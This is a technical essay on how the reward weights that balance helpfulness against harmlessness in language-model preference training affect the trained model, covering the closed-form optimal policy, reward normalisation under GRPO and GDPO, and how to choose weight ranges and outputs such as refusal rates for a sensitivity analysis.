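# Sensitivity Analysis of Reward Weights in Multi-Objective Preference Training

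## What reward weights do in preference training

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers train the model to produce responses that people prefer. People judge responses on more than one quality, and these qualities can conflict. For example, a response may be helpful but dangerous. So developers often score each quality separately, multiply each score by a number called its reward weight, and add the results. The model then learns to produce responses with a high total.

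Someone has to choose the reward weights, and no measurement determines what they should be. Sensitivity analysis is a set of mathematical methods for tracing uncertainty in a result back to uncertain inputs. When the inputs are reward weights and the result is the trained model's behaviour, it can show which uncertain weight needs to be chosen most carefully.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and when viewed as this probability distribution, it is called a policy. Developers usually train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example responses, and only then use human comparisons, as described in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One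 response suggests an apology and a new date, while the other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. A labeller marks the first as better.

That mark gives an order but no amount. To get numbers out of many such marks, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

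$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the formula follows from assuming that the labeller perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived score. This assumption gives exactly the same formula if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

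A reward model is a neural network that supplies the scores. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is close to zero when the network scores the winner far above the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher.

Two features of these scores matter for anyone who later multiplies them by a weight. Their zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every response to a prompt leaves all the differences alone. Their unit is not arbitrary: a gap of 1 always stands for a 73% preference, and doubling every score would amount to claiming that the labellers were more decisive than they were. A weight therefore multiplies a quantity with a meaning, at least until somebody rescales the reward model's output. (All this presumes that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds,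 and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways in which it fails, among them preferences that run in circles and labellers who disagree with one another.)

### Adding the rewards together

If one set of labellers compares responses for helpfulness and another compares them for harmlessness, the result is two reward models. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes a typical current set-up, with a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness cost model from the same project supplying the two rewards for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Training needs one number to maximise, and any rule that turns several rewards into one is a scalarisation. The commonest is the weighted sum,

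$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $w_i$ the weight on reward $i$.

Rewards can be combined in ways other than a weighted sum, and some of these change or remove the question of how to set the weights. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, allow the sum to be replaced by the lowest expected reward or a smoothed version of it. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, adds products, strict orders of priority, and constraints. Under a constraint, the developer sets a ceiling on expected harm, and training raises the weight on harm whenever the model exceeds it, so the uncertain number is the ceiling rather than the weight. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also has no such weight, because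 a response with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. Paunova also objects to weighted sums in general because fixed weights presuppose one correct trade-off, while different deployments call for different ones. This objection is fair, and it is also a reason to find out how much the results depend on the weights.

With the sum in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

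$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y)\Big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before reward training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by taking the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree. Beta sets the strength of the penalty. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model and keeps the responses varied. Without it, the policy that maximizes the objective gives the single top-scoring response every time.

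In a toy case from Takakura and colleagues with no penalty, a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward, $1 - y^2$, is highest at 0, and the other, $1 - (1 - y)^2$, is highest at 1. With equal weights, the best policy always outputs 0.5, which maximises neither reward. Differentiating the weighted sum gives the best output for unequal weights, $w_2 / (w_1 + w_2)$, which depends only on the ratio of the weights. When beta is above zero, their overall scale matters too.

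### The best policy, written out

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y)\Big)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the weighted reward sum divided by $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

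The formula is easier to use as a statement about two responses, because $Z(x)$ then cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i \big[ r_i(A) - r_i(B) \big]$$

The left side is the log-odds of $A$ against $B$. It equals the reference policy's log-odds plus a term for each reward, which is the difference between its scores for $A$ and $B$ times its weight over beta. A reward that scores both responses the same adds nothing, whatever its weight. Weights and beta enter only as ratios, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving beta. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a choice rule of the same form for two actions, where the designer gives a task objective weight $w$ and a conduct objective weight $1 - w$. The "inverse temperature" $\gamma$ sets how closely choices follow the scores and corresponds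 to one over beta. The weights and $\gamma$ affect choices only through the products $\gamma w$ and $\gamma (1 - w)$.

### A model that answers or refuses

Suppose a model can only answer or refuse a borderline request, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The harmlessness reward scores refusing 2 points higher than answering, and the helpfulness reward scores answering 1 point higher than refusing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps mean that labellers judging harmlessness would pick the refusal 88% of the time, and labellers judging helpfulness would pick the answer 73% of the time. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, so its log-odds are zero, and beta is 1.

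Write $w_s$ for the weight on harmlessness ($s$ for safety) and $w_h$ for the weight on helpfulness. Then

$$\text{log-odds of refusal} = 2 w_s - w_h.$$

With both weights at 1 the log-odds are 1, and the model refuses $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of the time.

These numbers are invented, and real models do more than choose between two actions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows responses to a sexually explicit request from models trained with different weights. The model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refuses outright, while the one trained with 0.5 declines the explicit part but offers a milder romantic scene. Both responses would count as refusals in the two-action example, so the example would miss a difference that a user would notice at once.

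### How closely training follows the formula

Developers cannot train a language model to the exact optimum because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the expected reward and the divergence run over too many prompts and responses to compute. They instead sample some responses, estimate which way to adjust the policy, and repeat. The trained policy can remain far from the optimum. The helpfulness-and-safety runs in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* use a beta of 0.001 and evaluate the model at step 540. With that beta, the closed form would multiply every weighted reward gap by 1,000, so the optimal policy would almost always produce the higher-scoring of two responses, even if they differed by a single point. The policy at step 540 has probably not reached that optimum.

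The training algorithm can also change the effect of a reward weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the developer doubles both weights, the division cancels the doubling and leaves the policy's reward signal unchanged. Under the closed form, the same change would raise the refusal rate in the example from 73% to 88%. With GRPO on a summed reward, the ratio of the weights should therefore matter, but their common size should matter little or not at all.

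Some evidence suggests that the additive pattern still holds in real training. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, used nine sources of preference data and a method that fits the policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, each source then adds a fixed term to the log-odds between two responses, just as each reward does above. The researchers trained a model on each source alone, then summed the terms to predict the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses for models trained on three, six or nine sources in sequence. Across models from four families, the prediction errors were at most twice the difference between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

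That result is encouraging, but it measures errors relative to retraining noise, so the errors can still be large where the noise is large. It also concerns data sources that are either included or left out and trained on one after another, rather than rewards whose weights change gradually during reinforcement learning. The closed form is best treated as a good guide to the direction of a weight's effect but a poor guide to its size.

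### Which uncertainty matters more?

Suppose the developer is unsure of both weights in the example. Increasing the harmlessness weight $w_s$ from 1 to 1.5 raises the refusal rate from 73% to 88%. Increasing the helpfulness weight $w_h$ by the same amount instead lowers it from 73% to 62%. The change in the log-odds of refusal is exactly twice as large for $w_s$ as for $w_h$, but that alone does not settle which weight the developer should worry about more.

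The weight with the stronger pull doesn't necessarily contribute more uncertainty, because the developer may not be equally unsure of the two. Suppose she is confident of the harmlessness weight $w_s$ to within 0.1 but would accept any helpfulness weight $w_h$ between 0 and 2. Her doubt about $w_s$ then moves the log-odds by at most 0.2 either way, while her doubt about $w_h$ moves them by up to 1. The helpfulness weight accounts for most of her uncertainty about the model's behaviour, even though it has the weaker pull. Finding which weight contributes more therefore requires knowing both how the policy responds to each weight and how uncertain each weight is.

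Sensitivity analysis is easy to confuse with the search for good weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) is an example of such a search. Its method adjusts the weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity during training. The weight on conciseness soon settled at about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. This shows a developer which weights worked well by the chosen measure, but not how differently the model would have behaved if the conciseness weight had stayed at 0.3. A weight can have a clear best value and still hardly affect the behaviour the developer cares about.

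A sensitivity analysis of reward weights compares whole models, each trained with different weights. Explaining a single response is a different task, although it can use some of the same mathematics. *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward for one response among its tokens or longer spans, so that training can credit the parts of the text that earned it. It does this with Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

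### What researchers have published

No one appears to have carried out such an analysis in full. Seven differently worded searches of arXiv and the wider web on 4 December 2026 found no study that computes Sobol indices (the standard variance-based measures of sensitivity) or Shapley effects over the reward weights of a trained language model. A developer may have done this privately, but only related work is public.

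The theory is mature. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) restates definitions that go back to the 1990s, which split the variance of an output into a part for each input acting alone and parts for inputs acting in combination. It also says that a standard design needs $N(p + 2)$ evaluations for $p$ inputs, where $N$ is the size of the basic sample. With two weights and an $N$ of 500, that means training and measuring 2,000 models, which alone would explain much of why the study is missing.

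Machine-learning researchers have also used the theory to rank hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes the usual tool, functional ANOVA, which fits a fast approximation to finished runs and splits up the approximation's variance. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) applies it to three reinforcement-learning algorithms on control tasks and grid worlds, and *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) uses Shapley values for a similar purpose. The largest of these studies, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), uses a simpler measure, each setting's share of the total rank correlation with performance. The learning rate ranked first for every algorithm on 54 Atari games. On continuous-control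 tasks, the top-ranked setting could change with the environment, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

One older study of this kind, *Learning to Design RNA* (2018), includes a reward parameter. Its functional ANOVA ranked the exponent applied to the reward among the four most important settings, along with the learning rate. But the system designs RNA sequences, and the exponent reshapes a single reward instead of balancing it against another, as a weight does.

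In work closer to language models, researchers commonly test their reward weights by sweeping them. *ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning in models that handle images and text, takes the typical approach of varying one weight at a time while holding the rest fixed. This design cannot show whether the effect of one weight depends on the value of another.

The most closely related work is by Tamine and colleagues, who compute Shapley values for language model training. Computing them directly for nine data sources would have required 511 training runs, one for every combination, but the additive pattern let them use only nine. They then scored the combinations with three separate reward models, and the sources that did well under one mostly did well under the others. However, their Shapley values divide the credit for improving on the base model among datasets that a developer either uses or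 leaves out, and do not measure the effect of uncertainty about whether a weight should be 0.8 or 1.2.

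## Choosing the weights, ranges and outputs to study

The effect of a reward weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, and under some training methods changing the weight does nothing. An analyst therefore has to establish what the weights mean before asking whether the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters. She then has to choose which weights to vary, how far to vary them, and which behaviour to measure. She has to make all these choices before the first training run, and any of them can change which weight appears most important.

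### A written weight is not an importance

Publishers of league tables have the same problem. A university ranking or a development index is usually a weighted sum of several scores, and readers take the weights as statements of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, tested that reading on six published indices. For each component score $x_i$ they estimated how much the variance of the overall score $y$ would fall, on average, if one could fix $x_i$:

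$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

They estimated the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]$ by fitting a smooth curve to the plot of $y$ against $x_i$, because a straight line often fitted badly. They then compared the ratios of these shares with the ratios of the published weights.

A component's weight rarely matched its measured importance. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 1/9 and GDP per capita a weight of 1/3, yet fixing either would have cut the variance by a similar amount, 81% and 84%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the components are correlated.) The Sustainable Society Index gave two components equal weights of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth. Only the 2010 edition of the Human Development Index came close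 to its stated aim. For the other five indices, Paruolo and colleagues also solved for the weights that would produce the stated importance, and four of the solutions included a negative weight.

They explain the mismatch with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. By the formula, publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the total and the others for 1/9 each. If the weights stay equal and all three scores have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, fixing teaching would remove 66% of the variance in the total, and fixing publications only 23%.

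Weights set the exchange rate between objectives. If harmlessness has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, a response can lose two points of helpfulness for every point of harmlessness it gains and still have the same total. This rate doesn't depend on the variances or correlations of the scores.

The league-table analysis fixes the weights and lets the scores vary between universities, whereas a sensitivity analysis of reward weights varies the weights. The shares $S_i$, computed over a model's sampled responses, would therefore show which reward does most to separate those responses, not which uncertain weight matters most. But both analyses depend on the scale of the scores. In the running example, the log-odds of refusal are $2w_s - w_h$, and the model refuses 73% of the time when both weights are 1. Halving every harmlessness score reduces the gap in that score between refusing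 and answering from 2 points to 1. With both weights still at 1, the log-odds become $w_s - w_h = 0$, and the refusal rate drops to 50%.

Rewards can easily end up on different scales. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the helpfulness reward model starts from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and learns from comparisons of general conversations. The safety reward model starts from one with 8 billion and learns from expert judgements on adversarial prompts, so a one-point gap may not represent the same strength of preference in both models. Other developers set the scale by hand. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the safety reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly. Doubling those three numbers would have the same effect on the total reward as doubling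 the safety weight.

### What normalising does to a weight

A common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation before applying the weight. Under the reference policy of the running example, which refuses half the time, the standard deviation is 1 for harmlessness scores and 0.5 for helpfulness scores. After the division, refusing and answering are 2 points apart on both rewards, so the log-odds of refusal become $2w_s - 2w_h$ and equal weights give a refusal rate of 50%. The advantage is that halving the harmlessness scores beforehand no longer changes the result. The drawback is that the developer has discarded the labellers' greater decisiveness about harmlessness (88% against 73%). Her weights now set the trade-off between standard deviations of the two rewards instead of between points.

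When a researcher normalises each reward by its standard deviation, the responses she uses to compute it also matter. If she measures it once, on a fixed set of responses from the reference policy, normalising only changes the reward's units, and she can convert any weight back. Some training algorithms instead recompute it for every prompt, so the conversion can differ between prompts.

GRPO, for example, normalises the weighted sum within each prompt's group of responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can erase real differences. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and let the first response fail both. The second response gets the same advantage, the number that sets how strongly training favours it, whether it passes one test or two. Their alternative normalises each reward separately within the group and only then applies the weights:

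$$A = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_i)}$$

A last step normalises $A$ across the whole batch of prompts. Before that step, passing both tests in the pass-or-fail example now earns twice the advantage of passing one.

Under this rule, the effective weight on the raw score is $w_i / \mathrm{sd}(r_i)$, which differs from prompt to prompt. If the harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, a written weight of 1 gives an effective weight of 1 on the first and 10 on the second. A prompt whose responses hardly differ in harmlessness can therefore count as much as one whose responses differ greatly. The effective weight also drifts during training, because the responses to a prompt tend to become more alike. An analyst should vary the written weights, since the developer sets those, but should also log the standard deviations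 so that she can calculate the effective weights.

Normalising the rewards equalises their spread but does not change the correlations between them. In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) simulated five standardised scores and gave the last two twice the weight of the others, which should make their shared variance with the total four times as large. This held when the correlations among the scores were nearly uniform, but not when they varied widely. Multiplying the weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix restored the intended ratio every time. This correction may be sensible for an index of funds or countries, but it is dubious for rewards because it can turn a positive weight negative, and a negative weight on harmlessness would train the model to be harmful. It also cannot be used in the two-action example, because the two rewards are perfectly opposed and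 their correlation matrix has no inverse. It seems better to keep the weights as exchange rates and report the shares of variance alongside them.

### Which numbers are free to vary

The running example has three parameters, $w_s$, $w_h$ and beta, but only two quantities that can affect behaviour, $w_s/\beta$ and $w_h/\beta$, because the weights and beta enter the closed-form policy only as ratios. An analyst who varied all three parameters independently would vary the overall strength of the rewards twice, and would attribute to beta some effects that scaling both weights by the same factor could also produce.

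The simplest option is to fix beta and vary the weights. Each weight then affects both the balance between the rewards and their combined strength relative to the penalty. This suits a developer who has already chosen beta and does not plan to change it, but the results may not carry over to another model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of open models, gives a beta of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. By the closed form, the same reward would be twice as strong relative to the penalty in the larger models.

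She can instead fix how far the policy moves, adjusting beta after each change of weights until the KL divergence from the reference policy hits a target. This lets her compare weights at equal drift, which is useful if the worry is that large weights simply push the model further in every direction. It requires extra runs, since each setting needs its own search for beta. The running example is too small for this approach. With only two actions and an even reference policy, a divergence of 0.11 allows only a refusal rate of 73% or 27%, so changing the weights can only switch the policy between those two rates.

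The third approach is to study only the ratio $w_s / w_h$. This is the natural choice for GRPO, which cancels a common factor in the weights, and for GDPO, whose batch step does the same. Beta still has to be studied separately. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions with a search engine, gives the KL penalty its own coefficient, separate from the weighted, normalised rewards. Doubling every weight in that setup changes almost nothing, but halving beta still loosens the penalty, so the rule for trading beta against the weights no longer applies.

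Developers often require the weights to sum to one. With two rewards this leaves a single input: if $w_s = w$ and $w_h = 1 - w$, the log-odds of refusal are $3w - 1$. Raising the harmlessness weight by 0.1 necessarily lowers the helpfulness weight by 0.1, and the question of which of them matters more has no answer. (The rule also fixes the overall strength. With $w = 0.5$ the refusal rate is 62%, against 73% when both weights are 1, although the balance is identical.)

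With three or more weights that sum to one, several inputs remain, but they cannot vary independently, and that complicates the indices in ways that the treatment of correlated weights takes up. Log-ratios avoid the difficulty at the outset. The analyst picks one reward as a reference, say the third, and works with

$$z_1 = \log \frac{w_1}{w_3}, \qquad z_2 = \log \frac{w_2}{w_3}.$$

Any pair of real numbers corresponds to exactly one set of positive weights, which she recovers from $w_3 = 1/(1 + e^{z_1} + e^{z_2})$, $w_1 = e^{z_1} w_3$ and $w_2 = e^{z_2} w_3$, so she can draw $z_1$ and $z_2$ independently. Doubling a ratio and halving it are steps of equal size on this scale, which matches how people usually think about exchange rates. One drawback is that zero has no logarithm, so she has to handle dropping a reward separately. Another is that $z_1$ describes the balance between rewards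 1 and 3, so its influence can change if she picks a different reference reward.

Log-ratios also expose gaps in a design. The fixed-weight baselines in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* use accuracy, conciseness and clarity weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). With clarity as the reference, the log-ratio for accuracy is 0.69, 0 and −0.41, but the log-ratio for conciseness is 0 in all three, so even repeated runs could not separate the effects of the conciseness and clarity weights.

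### When the weight is not a fixed input

Some methods have no weight to vary, or have one whose value depends on the training run. In these cases, the analyst needs to find the number that a person chose.

Under a constraint, that number is the ceiling on harm, and the weight on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, follows from it. Suppose the ceiling in the running example lets the model answer at most 20% of the time. The model must then refuse 80% of the time, which requires log-odds of 1.39. The multiplier settles at 1.19 with a helpfulness weight of 1 and at 1.69 with a helpfulness weight of 2. The refusal rate is 80% in both cases because, as long as the constraint binds, it depends only on the ceiling, not the helpfulness weight.

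When weighting is dynamic, the inputs to vary depend on the algorithm. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* presents two methods. One keeps the developer's weights fixed and multiplies the weighted sum of rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the set of best trade-offs found so far. It scales every reward equally and so doesn't change their balance, which means the developer's weights remain the natural inputs. The other method computes the weights during training, so the analyst should vary the starting weights and any setting that controls how fast the weights change, and treat the computed weights as outputs.

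The mix of training data can also act as a weight. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine safely, applies a utility reward to prompts from one dataset and a safety reward to prompts from another, so no response receives both. If a fraction $q$ of the prompts comes from the safety dataset and the safety reward has a multiplier $\lambda$, the average objective weights safety against utility in the ratio $q\lambda / (1 - q)$. Changing $q$ can therefore stand in for changing $\lambda$, although it also changes which prompts the model trains on. The share $q$ is the safer input to study, because $\lambda$ cancels if training divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

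*Llama 2* used a gate to choose each response's reward. A response received its safety score if the prompt was tagged as a possible safety risk or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. The inputs to vary are the threshold and the rule for tagging prompts. On an untagged prompt, raising a response's safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 switches its reward from the safety score to the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. These figures give an idea of the range worth trying, since a higher threshold would flag more unsafe responses but also more safe ones.

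Products of rewards have no weights either. The safe-completion reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is $h \cdot s$, where helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both run from 0 to 1, and multiplying either factor by a constant only rescales the product. The developer can instead choose how the grader scores borderline cases, which get values of $s$ between 0 and 1. For example, a fully safe redirection with $h = 0.5$ gets a reward of 0.5. A detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ that slightly breaks the rules gets 0.45 if its safety score is 0.5, but 0.54 if its safety score is 0.6, so the grader's choice between these scores determines which response wins. The safety score for a borderline violation is therefore a good input to vary. A more abstract input is an exponent $b$ in $h \cdot s^b$, which acts as a weight on the logarithm of the safety score.

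The smoothed minimum that Takakura and colleagues allow does keep its weights:

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_i w_i \, e^{-\gamma R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero and the weights sum to one, the expression is nearly the weighted average of the $R_i$. As $\gamma$ grows, the expression approaches the lowest $R_i$ and the weights gradually stop mattering, so a study of the weights should vary $\gamma$ too.

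### Ranges and distributions

Each input also needs a probability distribution describing how unsure the developer is of its value. The ranges that developers have already tried are an obvious starting point. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares equal weights on non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness (1:1:1) with skewed ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4. The skewed runs trained unstably and scored worse. A developer who has seen this would not seriously consider a ratio of four, so the range should stop short of it. Otherwise, a few failed runs with settings that nobody would release could account for most of the variance and determine how the inputs are ranked.

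A range can also be too narrow. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. They held the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. At 0.25 the share clearly rose under both, so an analyst who varied this weight only between 0.5 and 1 would have called it unimportant by mistake.

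The shape of the distribution within a range also matters. If the ratio of the first reward's weight to the second's could lie anywhere from 0.25 to 4, a uniform distribution places 80% of the probability above 1, which introduces an unintended preference for the first reward. A distribution uniform in the logarithm of the ratio places half the probability on each side of 1.

Elicitation, a structured way of asking people for their judgements, can supply both the centre and the spread. Paruolo and colleagues describe the usual method for composite indicators, in which experts divide 100 tokens among the components. They object that experts treat the tokens as measures of importance, while the formula uses them as exchange rates. Suppose an expert gives 80 tokens to harmlessness and 20 to helpfulness. If she means harmlessness should account for four times as much of the variance in the total,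 the weights on standardised, uncorrelated rewards should be 2 to 1, because a reward's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight. If she means one point of harmlessness is worth four of helpfulness, the weights should be 4 to 1.

It is probably better to ask experts about exchange rates directly, by showing them pairs of responses with known scores. If an expert finds refusing and answering equally good in the running example, then for her 2 points of harmlessness offset 1 point of helpfulness, so her helpfulness weight is twice her harmlessness weight. If three experts give ratios of 1, 2 and 4, the mean and standard deviation of their log-ratios are both 0.69, which is enough for a rough distribution. With enough comparisons of overall quality, a developer can instead estimate the weights statistically, though the errors in such estimates are often correlated.

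### The behaviour to measure

How important a weight is depends on which property of the trained model is measured. Three outputs suit the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness: the refusal rate on benign prompts, the rate of harmful compliance (how often the model carries out harmful requests), and the average score from a held-out reward model, one that played no part in training. Meta's researchers used a measure similar to the third to check Llama 2. They scored it with a more general reward model trained on open datasets, in case the training rewards had drifted away from human preferences, and reported no drift. The weighted training reward is a poor output because it contains the weights, so its value would change with them even if every trained model behaved identically.

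A single figure for benign and harmful prompts, such as the share that the model handles correctly, can hide opposite changes in the two groups. Suppose a harmful request has the reward gaps of the running example, so that the log-odds of refusing it are $2w_s - w_h$. Suppose also that for a benign question, refusing scores 1 point higher on harmlessness and answering scores 2 points higher on helpfulness, so that the log-odds of refusing are $w_s - 2w_h$. The table shows the effect of doubling the harmlessness weight while the helpfulness weight stays at 1.

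| | $w_s = 1$ | $w_s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 27% | 5% |
| Benign questions refused | 27% | 50% |
| Correct responses, half of each kind | 73% | 73% |

The second model refuses half of the benign questions, but the combined figure falls only slightly, from 73.1% to 72.6%. The harmlessness weight would therefore appear to have almost no influence in an analysis based on those two settings.

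The same kind of cancellation occurs in real evaluations. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports its results separately for benign, dual-use (could serve either purpose) and malicious prompts. In a controlled comparison on requests about illicit behaviour, the new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts and slightly less safe on malicious ones. A single average over the category would have combined the gain and the loss. The analyst should therefore compute indices separately for each kind of prompt and combine them only if she can say how much each kind counts, which means choosing another set of weights.

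How the evaluation scores a response needs the same care. OpenAI's researchers measured helpfulness only on responses that their grader had judged safe. This separates helpfulness from safety, but the set of safe responses changes with the reward weights. A weight could appear to raise helpfulness only because it made the less helpful responses unsafe, which removes them from the average. In a rate of harmful compliance, a vague hint and a full set of instructions each count as one failure. On prompts about biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from the older o3. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, but the gap is wide enough to justify studying the severity of failures as well as their frequency.

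## How a trained policy responds when a weight changes

After choosing the weights, ranges and outputs, an analyst still needs to know the shape of the response, meaning how each output changes as a weight changes. As the harmlessness weight rises, the refusal rate may climb steadily, level off, or jump almost at once from one extreme to the other. The shape determines how far she can trust a measurement made at a single setting of the weights.

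### The slope at one setting

For the closed-form policy, the effect of a small change in a weight has an exact formula. Let $f(x, y)$ be any property of a response that the analyst can score, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Differentiating the log of the policy with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^*(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i} = \frac{r_i(x, y) - \mathbb{E}[r_i]}{\beta},$$

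where the average $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$ comes from the normaliser $Z(x)$. Raising a weight therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average on that reward, and less likely if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by $f$ and averaging over the policy's responses gives the slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_i)}{\beta}$$

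The refusal rate rises with the harmlessness weight if the policy's refusals score higher on harmlessness, on average, than its answers. If the averages are equal, a small change in the weight doesn't affect the refusal rate.

In the running example, refusing scores 2 points higher than answering on harmlessness. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the covariance is $2p(1-p)$. The table shows how this covariance changes as the harmlessness weight $w_s$ rises, with the helpfulness weight $w_h$ and beta both fixed at 1.

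| $w_s$ | Refusal rate | Slope per unit of $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.09 |
| 2.45 | 98% | 0.039 |

The slope at a 98% refusal rate is less than a tenth of the slope at 50%, although the rewards and beta are the same. A straight line with the slope measured at 50% would reach 100% refusal at $w_s = 1.5$, where the true rate is 88%. An analyst who measured the slope only at 98% would conclude that the harmlessness weight has little effect, which is false over most of the range.

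The formula needs only one trained model. The analyst samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with every reward model, records which are refusals, and computes the covariances. The same sample gives the slope of every output with respect to every weight. Each covariance has to be computed within a prompt and then averaged over prompts, because a reward's arbitrary zero point can differ from one prompt to the next.

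She will also need many samples where the behaviour is nearly uniform. If a model refuses 98% of the time and she draws eight responses per prompt, about 85% of the prompts will have eight refusals and a covariance of exactly zero. The estimate then depends on the few remaining prompts, where the model answered at least once.

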